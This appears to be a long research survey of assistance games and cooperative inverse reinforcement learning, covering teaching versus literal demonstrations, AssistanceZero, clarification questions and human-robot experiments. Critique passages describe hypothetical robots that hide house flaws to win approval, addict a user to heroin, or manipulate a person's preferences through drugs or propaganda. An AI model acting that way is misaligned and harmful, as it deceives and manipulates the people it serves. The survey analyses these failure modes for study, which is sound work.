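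### Why an expert demonstration is not the best lesson

In the example, the person moves first and then the robot works alone. A literal human makes two of whichever item she prefers, and one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this and sees her make two staples concludes that θ is below 0.5, and 0.25 on average, so its best move is to make 90 staples.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly better. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot makes 90 more, which are worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.1 later.

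Making two staples earns a total of 92·(1 − θ), and making one of each earns 51, so one of each is better once θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45. The same calculation for two paperclips gives an upper limit of 51/92, or about 0.55. The robot's responses are still optimal when she plays this way, so neither player can gain by changing strategy. The example proves that an expert demonstration is not always the best reply to a robot that expects one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from giving expert demonstrations.

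The gain in this example is small because teaching changes what she does only in the 11% of cases where she has almost no preference. Averaged over all values of θ, the total reward rises from 69 to about 69.3.

The paper also reports a simulation on a grid. A person steers the robot for the first half of the time, then the robot starts again from a random square and has to collect reward by itself. Each square's reward depends on how close it is to several fixed points. The simulated teacher chooses the path τ that maximises

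φ(τ)·θ − η·‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) records how much time the path spends near each point, and φ_θ is the record the robot would expect from someone with her true θ. The first term is the reward along the path. The second term, weighted by η, penalizes her for giving the robot a misleading record.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 reward functions at random and compared this teacher with an expert who simply collected as much reward as possible. The robot lost less reward after the teacher's demonstrations, and its estimate of the reward function was closer to the truth on two other measures (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 for each). This held with three fixed points and with ten. The teacher did best when the robot assumed she was moderately rational. A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing from her demonstrations. One that assumes near-perfect behaviour expects the same path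 under many different reward functions, so she cannot show it which one is hers.

These results come from a simulated teacher that knew exactly how the robot learned, while the robot still assumed it was watching a literal human. The experiment therefore shows what a person can gain by teaching a robot that doesn't expect to be taught, but it leaves out any gain from the robot expecting it.

### Planning for two players at once

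Planning for both players is hard because each one's best move depends on the other's beliefs. The robot needs a belief about what the person wants, she needs a belief about that belief, and so on without end. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by imagining a coordinator who plans for both players before the person learns θ. The coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "prepare tomatoes if you want soup and bread if you want a sandwich". Once she learns θ, she takes the action the rule prescribes.

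This leaves a single decision-maker who must act without knowing one fact. Such a problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, and algorithms for it already exist. The paper proves that the coordinator can do as well as any pair of policies. It also shows that the robot can act optimally using only the current state and its current belief about θ, without remembering the whole history.

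But the coordinator has many rules to choose from. If the person has four possible actions, there are 16 rules for two recipes and more than a million for ten.

The coordinator also assumes that both players will carry out its plan. Nobody can program a person, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the assumption clearly infeasible, though they think the plans might help train people as teachers. The woman who marks down good jokes could click honestly if she knew that the chatbot treated a thumbs-up as approval of one joke and nothing more, since she and the chatbot share the goal of getting her the answers she likes. But without coordination, the chatbot's maker might change it to work this way without her finding out. She would then keep clicking thumbs-down on good jokes, and the chatbot would wrongly infer that she disliked them.

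### A noisy teacher and a robot that expects one

The coordinator's solution also requires a person who never makes mistakes. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Jaime Fisac, Anca Dragan and their colleagues replace her with one based on a 2014 model of teaching from cognitive science. In that model, a teacher tends to choose examples that lead the pupil to the right idea, and the pupil knows this and interprets the examples accordingly. The robot's teacher cares about the task instead, and her choices follow a Boltzmann formula:

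P(aᴴ) ∝ exp(β·Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ))

Here b is the robot's current belief about θ, and Q is the team's expected total reward from this point on. An action that corrects a wrong belief has a higher Q, so she is more likely to choose it. This is close to the extended formula with κ = 1 for a person who correctly predicts the robot's later behaviour.

The robot uses the same formula to interpret what she does. This makes the problem circular, because Q depends on how the robot will update its belief, and the update depends on Q. The researchers therefore work backwards from the last step of the task, looking for a solution in which Q and the update are consistent with each other.

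In one test of the method, set in a simulated kitchen, a person wants soup but the robot believes that she wants salad, which needs spinach. She waits instead of adding spinach. If the robot expects her to teach it, it infers that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, and it helps to make soup. If it expects a literal human, it fails to infer what she wants from the same behavior.

The researchers then computed how often the team would cook the right dish when there were four recipes:

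| | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | No mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal human, and a robot that expects one | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pedagogic human, and a robot that expects one | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

When people choose almost at random, teaching hardly helps. At β = 5 it more than doubles the success rate, and a noisy teacher does better than a literal human who makes no mistakes. But the simulated people followed exactly the model the robot assumed, and they shared its conventions. In the paper's example of how conventions could differ, a person has a red button and a blue one, and the robot could take red to mean "fetch the red object" or "fetch the blue object". Either works if both players agree, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer the one most people would guess.

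### A faster method, and a test of wrong assumptions

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives an algorithm that searches only over the robot's plans instead of through all the coordinator's rules. The person knows θ and can see the state, so once the algorithm has fixed a plan for the robot, it can calculate the value of each of her actions for each θ and work out what she would do.

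With two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds, which is about 3,500 times faster. The old method ran out of memory with four recipes, but the new one solved problems with up to six recipes in less than half a second.

The new method also works with people who make mistakes, provided that their choices depend on the values of their actions, as in Boltzmann rationality. This let Malik and colleagues test what happens when the robot's model of the human is wrong. They simulated four kinds of people in a kitchen with four recipes, and paired each kind of person with robots that assumed each of the four kinds. The table gives the share of attempts in which the team made the right dish.

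| Actual person | Robot assumes perfect teacher | Robot assumes noisy teacher | Robot assumes perfect literal human | Robot assumes noisy literal human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Noisy teacher | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Perfect literal human | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Noisy literal human | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

What the person did mattered much more than what the robot assumed. When she taught, a robot that assumed a perfect literal human did as well as one that assumed a teacher. The earlier kitchen results changed the person and the robot together, so much of the improvement there may have come from her teaching and not from the robot's expecting it. (Milli and Dragan offer a proof and data on which assumption is safer when the robot can't tell what kind of person it has.)

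Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people, ten of them with a technical background, cooked with two virtual robots. They told participants that one robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and the other an "observer" that would learn by watching. Averaged over all the tasks, the student did only marginally better (p = 0.08). It was clearly better with five recipes, the hardest version, but not with two to four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the student, though the labels may have influenced them.

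Many participants said they behaved much the same way with both robots. One had picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. If people teach even when they know a robot doesn't expect it, the robot should perhaps always expect some teaching. But everyone in this study knew the robot had to guess the recipe, and each task lasted only two moves.

### Building houses with real people

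These kitchens had only a handful of recipes. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, set the cooperative game in a version of *Minecraft*, where players build things from blocks. The person sees a blueprint of a house and the assistant doesn't. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either of them earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, far too many for the exact methods.

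An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm hardly helped. Early in training it was usually wrong about where blocks should go, and it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from choosing what to do. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next action, and a search procedure uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves before choosing one. With a simulated person, its assistant built 27% of the house and cut the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 200 to 158.

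Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated person to train the assistant with, so they compared eight human models. Two were trained only to earn reward, and one of these approximated Boltzmann rationality. Three imitated recordings of five real people, who had built some houses alone and others with an expert human helper. The last three combined imitation with planning. The table shows both reward-based models, plus the imitation model and the combined model that used all the recordings.

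| Human model | Error in predicting real people's actions when alone | Share of a house built alone in 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-like | 12.2 | 96% |
| Planning for reward | 6.9 | 97% |
| Imitation | 1.9 | 17% |
| Imitation with planning | 2.0 | 44% |
| Real people | – | 42% |

The reward-based models built much faster than real people and predicted people's actions badly. The imitators predicted well but built too slowly, because their small errors accumulated. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight models. The assistants trained with the two reward-based models did worst. Six of the eight test partners were based on imitation, which gave the other assistants an advantage, but those six also resembled real people more closely.

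In the final study, 16 people each built the same house once for practice and then four more times: alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. They needed fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed others by itself.

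This is the best evidence so far that the cooperative game can produce an assistant that real people find useful. But the method leaves out much of what made the game cooperative. During training, the simulated person is a fixed part of the environment, and her policy is formally defined to depend on the state of the house and her goal, not on what the assistant believes. Any teaching she does has to come from the recordings. The recordings may not contain much teaching, because a model trained on people building alone predicted the actions of people with a helper almost as well as a model trained on people with a helper (errors of 2.15 and 2.06, respectively), but nine recordings of each kind are too few to be sure.

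The training also relied on knowing the blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that an assistance game gives the assistant no reason to fool the person, because its score depends on the true goal, not her approval. In *Minecraft*, the software can check each block against the blueprint. For chatbots, they suggest that another language model could judge whether a conversation had achieved a written goal, but the result would then be only as reliable as that model's judgment.

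### Three developments from 2026

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a simple task in which a robot that expects the person to be literal will build the wrong shape whatever she does. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

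Suppose she wants A, but the robot starts with a 20% belief in A. If she puts her block on top, she rules A out. If she puts it at the side, the robot reasons that someone who wanted A would always do this and that someone who wanted B would do it half the time. Its belief in A rises only to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × ½) = 1/3

So the robot still thinks B is more likely, puts its own block on top, and completes B. Assuming a higher β for her doesn't help, because both moves are equally good for someone who wants B. The same thing happens whenever the robot's initial belief in A is below one third.

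A robot that expects her to think about how it will react can escape the trap. It takes a block at the side to mean A and a block on top to mean B, so it is certain of her goal after one move. Lazarski and Fisac prove that a single round of such reasoning gives the best possible result in any game where each goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. They argue that such a robot is easier to correct even if its model of her is inaccurate. But a literal human who wants B would put her block at the side half the time, and this robot would then build A. The paper includes no study with real people, and its guarantee assumes that people are almost perfectly rational.

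*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the coordination problem. The person and the assistant play many rounds, the person's preference may change between rounds, and the two have to develop a shared code as they play. With five possible preferences and five actions each, there are almost ten million pairs of policies. The paper gives each player a separate algorithm, and in the long run the two together earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held belief in computer science is false.

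Nobody has to program the two players jointly, but the person still has to follow her own algorithm, which involves planning for both of them. The assistant also sees the reward after every round, whereas a chatbot sees only what a user does next, not how much she enjoyed the answer.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to language models that receive ambiguous requests. Its system, REVOIR, lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question and estimates how much that answer would improve its next action. It asks only if the improvement is worth the user's trouble of reading and answering. In simulated household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a system trained to ask questions,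 and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often answered right away instead of asking.

Language models also played the users in these tests. REVOIR's model of the user differed from the simulated user it was tested on, which makes the test fairer than most of the kitchen simulations. But the simulated user only answers questions and makes corrections. It doesn't withhold a correction to keep the system from inferring too much from it.

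### What happens if the person doesn't play her part

Critics of the 2016 proposal have described three cases in which the robot goes wrong even though its general knowledge of people is accurate. In each case, it interprets the person's actions as if she were playing the game optimally, even when it has good reason to know that she isn't.

In one case, her preferences run in a circle. Offered two options at a time, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Offered all three, she picks A, B and C in the ratio 1:2:3. The robot is considering two reward functions and gives each a probability of 50%:

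| | A | B | C | Cost of showing all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Second candidate | 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 |

A is worthless under both candidates, so the robot offers only B and C. It expects her to pick her favourite and earn 10, compared with 9 if it showed all three. She picks B, and the robot becomes confident in the first candidate. If it had shown all three, she would most often have picked C, which would have favoured the second. If it had offered A and B, she would have picked A, which fits neither candidate. The robot never sees the choices that would have revealed the problem, because it has no reason to offer those sets of options.

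In another case, the person wants to solve a mathematical puzzle but can't do it without a hint, which the robot could give her for a small penalty. The robot assumes she plays optimally, and an optimal player who wanted to solve the puzzle would do so unaided. When she gives up, the robot therefore concludes that she doesn't care about the puzzle, and it never gives the hint.

In the most worrying case, a robot builds houses. It can build openly, in which case 80% of its houses have no flaws, or it can hide any flaws so well that nobody will find them. The person then approves the house or has it torn down. An openly built house is worth 10 if she approves it, and any rejected house is worth 0. The robot doesn't know whether she hates or likes manipulation. An approved house built with manipulation is worth −100 if she hates manipulation and 11 if she likes it.

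Suppose the robot gives each possibility a probability of 50%, and she tears down openly built houses that have flaws. For a single house, building openly is better, with an average of 8 against 5.5 for a manipulative house. But the robot expects an optimal player who hates manipulation to reject a manipulative house, so building one seems a good way to learn what she wants. With these numbers, the test is worth making if there are at least three houses to build. A real person can't see the hidden flaws, so she approves the house. The robot concludes that she likes manipulation and keeps building manipulative houses, and she actually loses 100 on each one.

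Allowing for Boltzmann noise wouldn't prevent this. At β = 1, the formula implies that someone who hates manipulation has about a 1 in 10⁴³ chance of approving such a house. The more harm her approval does, the more strongly the robot treats it as evidence that she doesn't mind manipulation.

### Learning the wrong thing and rigging the lesson

One reply is that these are problems with the human model and not with the game. Malik and colleagues' method accepts many kinds of imperfect people, and AssistanceZero's simulated person comes largely from recordings. A robot whose model included people who get stuck on puzzles would give the hint. This reply works less well for the house. In the standard game both players see the state of the world, so a flaw that only the robot knows about has no place in it. (Work on assistants that hide information drops this assumption.)

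The reply doesn't work for circular preferences either, because no reward function fits all of the person's choices. A robot could treat some of them as errors, but it would have no good reason to treat one rather than another that way. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues more broadly that an assistance game represents uncertainty about which reward function a person has, but not about whether she has one. If some of her values can't be measured on a common scale, the robot is estimating a reward function that doesn't exist.

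Defenders also distinguish learning the wrong thing from manipulating what is learned. Consider a system in which an estimator infers what a person wants by a fixed rule, and an actor maximizes reward according to the estimator's final estimate. If the estimator counts every request for heroin as evidence that she values it, the actor has an incentive to get her addicted, because she will then keep asking for heroin and supplying it is an easy way to earn reward.

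A robot that solves the cooperative game has no such reason, because it uses the same beliefs to predict what she will do and to learn from it. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that she would value the drug, and that after a dose she would ask for more with a probability of 90% if she does value it and 10% if she doesn't. A request would raise its belief to 90%, and no request would lower it to 10%. It considers the two outcomes equally likely, so its belief after the test would still be 50% on average, and it can't plan to push that belief in a convenient direction. If it expected her to ask for more whether or not she valued the drug, a request wouldn't change its belief.

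The robot can still give her the drug to find out whether she likes it, misread her craving as a preference, and give her more. The result is just as bad for her, but the designer could correct this robot with a better human model, whereas the two-part system would keep searching for weaknesses in its estimator. The house-building robot is also learning wrongly rather than rigging anything, because the manipulative house is a fair test according to its model.

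The defence depends on the person's reward function staying the same during the game. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* considers a robot whose first action can change what she pursues, through trickery, drugs or propaganda. She will act on one reward function if the robot manipulates her and on another if it doesn't. The robot could treat her behaviour after manipulation as irrational, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that behaviour alone can't show which part of it is the error. Or the robot could treat the whole pattern as a single preference for the first thing if she is manipulated and the second if she isn't. Formally, it is then only learning about a fixed reward function. In practice, it will choose whichever of the two is easier to satisfy, and the distinction between learning wrongly and rigging no longer protects her.

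A commenter on the post suggests that the game may be unable to represent manipulation because the person's state of mind isn't part of the state that both players see. A designer would have to add a hidden mental state that the robot's actions can alter. Another commenter thinks the failing is minor, since an AI can hardly be expected to work out what someone wants if that person can't. The post's author replies that the problem is fundamental.

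## Demonstrations meant to teach: why the simpler robot learned more

In the cooperative game, a robot benefits from expecting the person to teach if the person really does, but a designer often can't know that in advance. Milli and Dragan therefore compare a *literal robot*, which assumes it is watching a literal human, with a *teaching-aware robot*, which assumes a pedagogic one. They prove that the literal robot is safer in one sense. In their tests on recordings of real people, it also did slightly better, even when those people were trying to teach.

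### What a walk on the pavement means

In the example of the grass and the pavement, a literal human who is allowed on both chooses each half the time, while a pedagogic human always chooses the grass. If the grass is off limits, both humans stay on the pavement.

Suppose the robot starts by giving each possibility 50%, and the person takes the pavement. For the literal robot, the probability that grass is fine becomes

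(½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3

The teaching-aware robot assumes that a teacher would have used the grass if she could. It puts the chance of her taking the pavement when grass is fine at 0 instead of ½, so it concludes that the probability that grass is fine is also 0.

Each robot can be wrong about whether the person is teaching. If a teacher avoids the grass because it is off limits, one walk is enough to establish that, but the literal robot still assigns a 1/3 probability to the grass being fine. This error only slows its learning, since the probability falls to 1/5 after a second walk on the pavement and 1/9 after a third. If a literal human just happens to take the pavement when the grass is fine, the teaching-aware robot becomes certain that the grass is off limits. When she crosses the grass the next day, the robot can't explain it, because it has already ruled out the possibility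 that the grass is fine.

To put numbers on this, suppose the robot reports a probability that grass is fine and loses the square of its distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if grass is fine and 0 if not. The average losses after one walk are:

| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 0.167 | 0.056 |
| Teaching-aware robot | 0.250 | 0 |

With either kind of person, the robot that is right about her does better. But the literal robot loses less when it is wrong.

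### A three-line proof

Milli and Dragan prove that the same ranking holds in any game in which the person and the robot share a payoff, U. Call the literal human H₀ and the robot that responds best to her R₀. The pedagogic human, H₁, adapts to R₀, and R₁ is the robot that responds best to H₁. Then:

- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁.
- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does.
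- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

The last two lines together show that a literal robot learning from a person who is teaching does at least as well as a teaching-aware robot learning from a literal person.

The shared payoff can be the reward they earn or the accuracy of the robot's inference. The robot has to respond optimally to the kind of person it assumes is teaching it. The person doesn't have to be optimal, but with the literal robot, her teaching must lead to at least as high a payoff as just doing the task would. If she teaches so clumsily that she confuses the robot, this condition fails and the proof no longer applies.

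The inequalities are also weak, so the payoffs may be equal. If the robots in the example only had to guess "fine" or "off limits", both would make the same guess after every walk, and it wouldn't matter which one the designer built.

The proof compares robot-person pairs in which both differ, but a designer can choose only the robot. In the table, the teaching-aware robot does 0.056 better than the literal robot if the person teaches and 0.083 worse if she doesn't, so it is the better choice if more than 60% of people teach. The proof gives no such threshold, and in another game the possible gain from expecting a teacher could be far larger than the possible loss. The proof does guarantee that the literal robot's worse result, over the two kinds of people, is at least as good as the teaching-aware robot's.

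In the kitchen simulations by Malik and colleagues, robots that wrongly expected a literal human did better than robots that wrongly expected a teacher, which fits the ranking.

### People who did the task and people who showed it

The recordings come from an experiment in *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016). Sixty people recruited online moved a marker across a grid to a yellow goal worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe. Each of the other three colors (orange, purple and cyan) could be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gives eight possible reward functions. Each point earned a bonus of two cents.

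Participants first practised with all eight reward functions. They worked out the colours by trial and error, then used what they had learned on a new grid. The researchers then told everyone which colours were safe in each round. One group only collected points. The researchers also told the other group that another person would watch their moves and then cross a different grid, and that this person's points would be added to the participant's own bonus. Data were missing for two people, which left 29 in each group.

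The people who were only doing the task took short routes. Those who were showing it wandered over several safe colours and stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available. They also looped back and forth, making an average of 1.38 returns to squares they had already visited, compared with 0.10 in the other group. Even so, both groups won about the same number of points (p = 0.80).

The loops are easier to understand with an example from the same paper. Suppose someone wants to teach the idea of even numbers with three examples. If she draws them at random from a list, she is as likely to get 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202, but the first set suggests that the idea is "the number 2". A good teacher picks the set that best rules out other ideas. The model that Ho and colleagues propose does this for paths:

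P(path | reward function) ∝ (the observer's belief in that reward function after seeing the path)^α

The observer in the formula is literal, and α measures how hard the teacher tries. At α = 0 she picks paths at random.

The researchers also gave the demonstrations to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which had no model of teaching. It recovered the reward functions better from people showing the task than from people just doing it. A learner can therefore benefit from teaching without modeling it, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found with their simulated teacher.

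### The literal robot wins by a little

Milli and Dragan ran their two robots on these demonstrations. Each robot started with all eight reward functions equally likely, updated the probabilities after every move, and chose the most probable function at the end. The literal robot modeled the person as Boltzmann-rational. The teaching-aware robot used the same model but added the extra term for teaching, weighted by κ, to the person's reward.

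As the proof predicts, the teaching-aware robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were showing it. When both robots watched people who were showing the task, the literal robot guessed correctly slightly more often, though the difference was not significant. The teaching-aware robot should have had a clear advantage there, and it did with simulated people who followed its model exactly, so real people must teach differently from the model.

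One possible reason is that some people in the showing group weren't really teaching. Milli and Dragan checked which model described each participant better. The literal model fit better for 89.7% of the people doing the task, while the teaching model fit better for only 70.0% of those showing it. In a simulation where people followed the teaching model 70% of the time and the literal model otherwise, the teaching-aware robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

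They also tried a finer mixture, in which each person switches between the two models from one move to the next:

P(move) = α · P(move if teaching) + (1 − α) · P(move if literal)

Here α is the probability of a teaching move. The best single value for the showing group was 0.5, though people varied a lot. Even a mixture with 1% of one model fitted the data far better than either model alone, probably because each model alone assigns almost no probability to some of the moves people made, and a small share of the other model prevents this. With α set to 0.5 for everyone, the teaching-aware robot was right 97% of the time in simulation, compared with 90% when α was set separately for each person.

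This explanation is not enough, because at 90% the teaching-aware robot would still beat the literal one, and with real people it didn't. People must also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified. One small example comes from a companion experiment by Ho and colleagues, where people showing others that the goal was in a particular corner often swerved on the way there, which the teaching model did not predict.

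The robots' settings may also be part of the reason. Milli and Dragan took them from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (2018), where Ho, Littman and colleagues had chosen values that made simulated paths look like real ones. That is a looser standard than a statistical fit, and other values might have put the teaching-aware robot slightly ahead.

### Better predictions, worse conclusions

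Milli and Dragan gave the teaching-aware robot a more accurate model of people, the mixture. The mixture predicted people's moves much better, but the robot's estimates of the reward function did not improve.

They use a small example to show how this can happen. A person has reward function A or B and can behave in three ways, x, y or z. The robot's designer has nine demonstrations:

| True reward function | x | y | z |
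|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In an accurate model, which matches these frequencies, someone with A does x two-thirds of the time and y one-third, and someone with B does y one-third of the time and z two-thirds. A skewed model has the same frequencies for A but swaps those for B, with y at two-thirds and z at one-third.

The accurate model predicts behaviour better. It assigns the nine demonstrations a joint probability of (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, about 0.0033, which is four times the skewed model's (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵.

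For inferring the reward function, only y matters, because x always means A and z always means B. Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities for A and B. After seeing y, the accurate model leaves them at one half each. Over the three demonstrations of y, the probability it gives to the right answers is (1/2)³, or 0.125. The skewed model gives A one-third and B two-thirds. Since B was the truth in two of the three cases, it scores (1/3)(2/3)², or about 0.148. (The paper prints (1/3)(2/3)³, which is about 0.099 and would contradict the claim, but the data contain only two such cases.)

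The skewed model does better because its error happens to offset the robot's wrong starting probabilities. The robot treats A and B as equally likely, but B is twice as common in the data. If the robot started with one-third for A and two-thirds for B, the accurate model would also score 0.148. In the grid experiment, every participant faced all eight reward functions once, so equal starting probabilities were correct and such an offset can't explain the result.

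The same thing can happen with correct starting probabilities if both models are imperfect, because much of what people do has nothing to do with what they want. Suppose 90% of people walk round an obstacle on the left out of habit, and 70% step on the colour that matches their reward function. One model includes the habit but treats the choice of colour as a coin toss. Another includes how colour depends on the reward but treats left and right as a coin toss. The first model gives a typical demonstration a probability of about 0.36, against 0.27 for the second, so a designer who picks human models by how well they predict behaviour would choose the first. A robot using that model, however, couldn't learn anything about the reward. Milli and Dragan suggest fitting models directly for inference instead, but they note that this is much harder to compute.

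### Learners that gained by expecting a teacher

Human observers did slightly better when they expected a teacher. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, showed the same 464 demonstrations to about 1,850 new people, one demonstration each, and asked which colours were safe. Half were told that the demonstrator was trying to show them the answer, which raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.14 (p < 0.05). Demonstrations from the showing group raised the odds by a factor of 1.5 (p < 0.001), so the demonstrator's behaviour mattered more than the observer's expectations.

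Observers who expected a teacher did not do detectably worse with people who had only been doing the task, although the proof suggests that they could. The instruction may have made observers pay closer attention, but Ho and colleagues report a similar pattern in simulated observers, which can't become more attentive. This is hard to reconcile with Milli and Dragan's result from the same recordings. However, Milli and Dragan counted a guess as correct only if it got all three colours right, while Ho and colleagues scored each colour separately. An advantage this small may well depend on such choices.

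A much larger advantage appears in work by Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*. Their teacher sees a batch of examples and picks one for the learner. An ordinary learner adjusts its estimate to fit that example. The teacher-aware learner also asks why the teacher passed over the others. It assumes that she follows a Boltzmann formula in which an example's usefulness takes the place of the reward:

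P(example) ∝ exp(β · how much closer the example would bring the learner to the truth)

The learner then updates its estimate as follows:

new estimate = old estimate − η·g − 2βη²·(g − ḡ)

Here η is a small step size, g is the direction in which the estimate's fit to the chosen example worsens fastest, and ḡ is the average of g over the batch, weighted by how likely the teacher was to choose each example. The learner moves opposite to g, and the last term pushes it further in whatever direction sets the chosen example apart from the rest. At β = 0 the last term disappears, leaving an ordinary learner.

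Yuan and colleagues prove that this learner makes at least as much progress per step as an ordinary one if β is large enough and the chosen example points towards the truth better than the runner-up does. With software teachers, it learned much faster on several tasks, including image classification, even when it saw only one of the examples the teacher had rejected.

They then asked 20 university students to teach both learners which squares on a five-by-five map were good, bad or neutral. At each step, a student saw the learner's current estimate of the map and ten arrows, each on a different square, showing which way to go from there. The student picked the arrow that would help most. The teacher-aware learner did significantly better on all five maps, though not as well as it did with a software teacher.

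When the researchers replaced the students with a program that picked arrows at random, the teacher-aware learner lost its advantage and its results varied more. It treated the random choices as deliberate teaching, as the teaching-aware robot does with a literal human's choices. With the students, the learner might have won just by taking bigger steps, because the extra term has about 20 times the weight of the ordinary one at the step size and β that the researchers typically used. But bigger steps did not help with the random program, which helps rule out that explanation.

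The students' task suited a learner that expects a teacher better than the coloured grid did. The learner knew exactly which ten arrows the student could have picked, while someone crossing a grid can take any of a huge number of paths. Before each choice, the students could see what the learner believed. The demonstrators on the grid never found out what anyone had learned from them. The students also had nothing to do except teach, so few of them can have been literal humans, whereas the demonstrators were also trying to reach a goal.

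### A robot that nobody can steer

Lazarski and Fisac argue, in reply to Milli and Dragan's concern, that a teaching-aware robot is easier to correct. Their block-building task, in which the literal robot builds shape B whatever the person does, lets us compare the two arguments. Suppose 20% of people want shape A, and the robot knows this.

| | People who are literal | People who teach |
|---|---|---|
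| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Teaching-aware robot | 60% | 100% |

These are the shares of people who get the shape they want. They match Milli and Dragan's ranking, and the literal robot again has the better worst case. With these numbers, the teaching-aware robot is the better choice if more than half of people teach.

But the averages don't show who gets the wrong shape. With the literal robot, everyone who wants A gets the wrong shape, whatever they do. With the teaching-aware robot, half of the literal people who want B get the wrong shape, and they could avoid this by learning to put their block on top. Lazarski and Fisac's argument is strong when people use a robot for months, because they have time to learn what it responds to. Milli and Dragan's caution seems more apt for a robot that sees one demonstration from a stranger.

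### A simple learner and a better-informed teacher

Milli and Dragan suggest that designers could make robots easier to teach instead of giving them more elaborate models of people. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) test a learner of roughly this kind. The teacher shows it two demonstrations and says which is better, and it discards every candidate reward function that contradicts this ranking. It interprets each comparison literally and infers nothing from the teacher's choice of pair.

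Learning can be faster when the teacher chooses the pairs. A learner that chooses its own question doesn't know the answer, so it can count on ruling out at most half of the remaining candidates, which is one bit of information. A teacher who knows the answer can pick a pair that rules out three-quarters, which is two bits. In simulation, a teacher who knew exactly what the learner believed needed about half as many rounds as a learner asking its own questions.

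The advantage shrinks when the teacher's idea of the learner goes out of date. Mirenzi and Admoni imagine a family teaching a robot to set the table. One person teaches it where the cutlery goes, another later corrects the position of the mug, and then the first returns and teaches the mug's position again. In a simulation with four teachers taking turns, this repetition reduced the advantage.

Their remedy turns the understanding statement from the card-sorting study into a comparison. The learner shows the teacher the comparison that would best correct her idea of what it believes. A simpler version reports a summary of the learner's beliefs.

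In an experiment, 101 people took turns teaching a robot with a simulated partner whose lessons they couldn't see. The robot ended up closer to the true reward function with statements tailored to a model of the teacher's mind than with plain summaries of the robot's beliefs or no statements. When the researchers counted only the improvement from participants' own rounds, the tailored statements still did better than no statements, but not better than the summaries. A plain summary may therefore be nearly as useful to a human teacher as a tailored statement.

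People can also learn to teach better. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) gave novices guidance from an algorithm that works out which demonstrations help a robot most. With eight demonstrations, the guidance improved the robot's learning by 89% on the skill the novices had practised and by 70% on skills they hadn't seen. Better teaching helps a robot that takes demonstrations literally, without any change to its model of the human.

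### How far one grid reaches

The coloured-grid experiment is good evidence that a robot doesn't always learn more by assuming that a person is teaching it. The evidence that literal robots learn more in general is weak, because only 29 people were teaching and the literal robot's lead over the teaching-aware one was small enough to be chance.

The demonstrators also thought they were teaching a person. Someone who believes a robot copies her moves exactly might avoid loops so that it doesn't learn to walk in circles. People who trained the virtual dog kept wrong ideas about how it learned even while they watched it, and a teaching-aware robot would have to model such ideas too.

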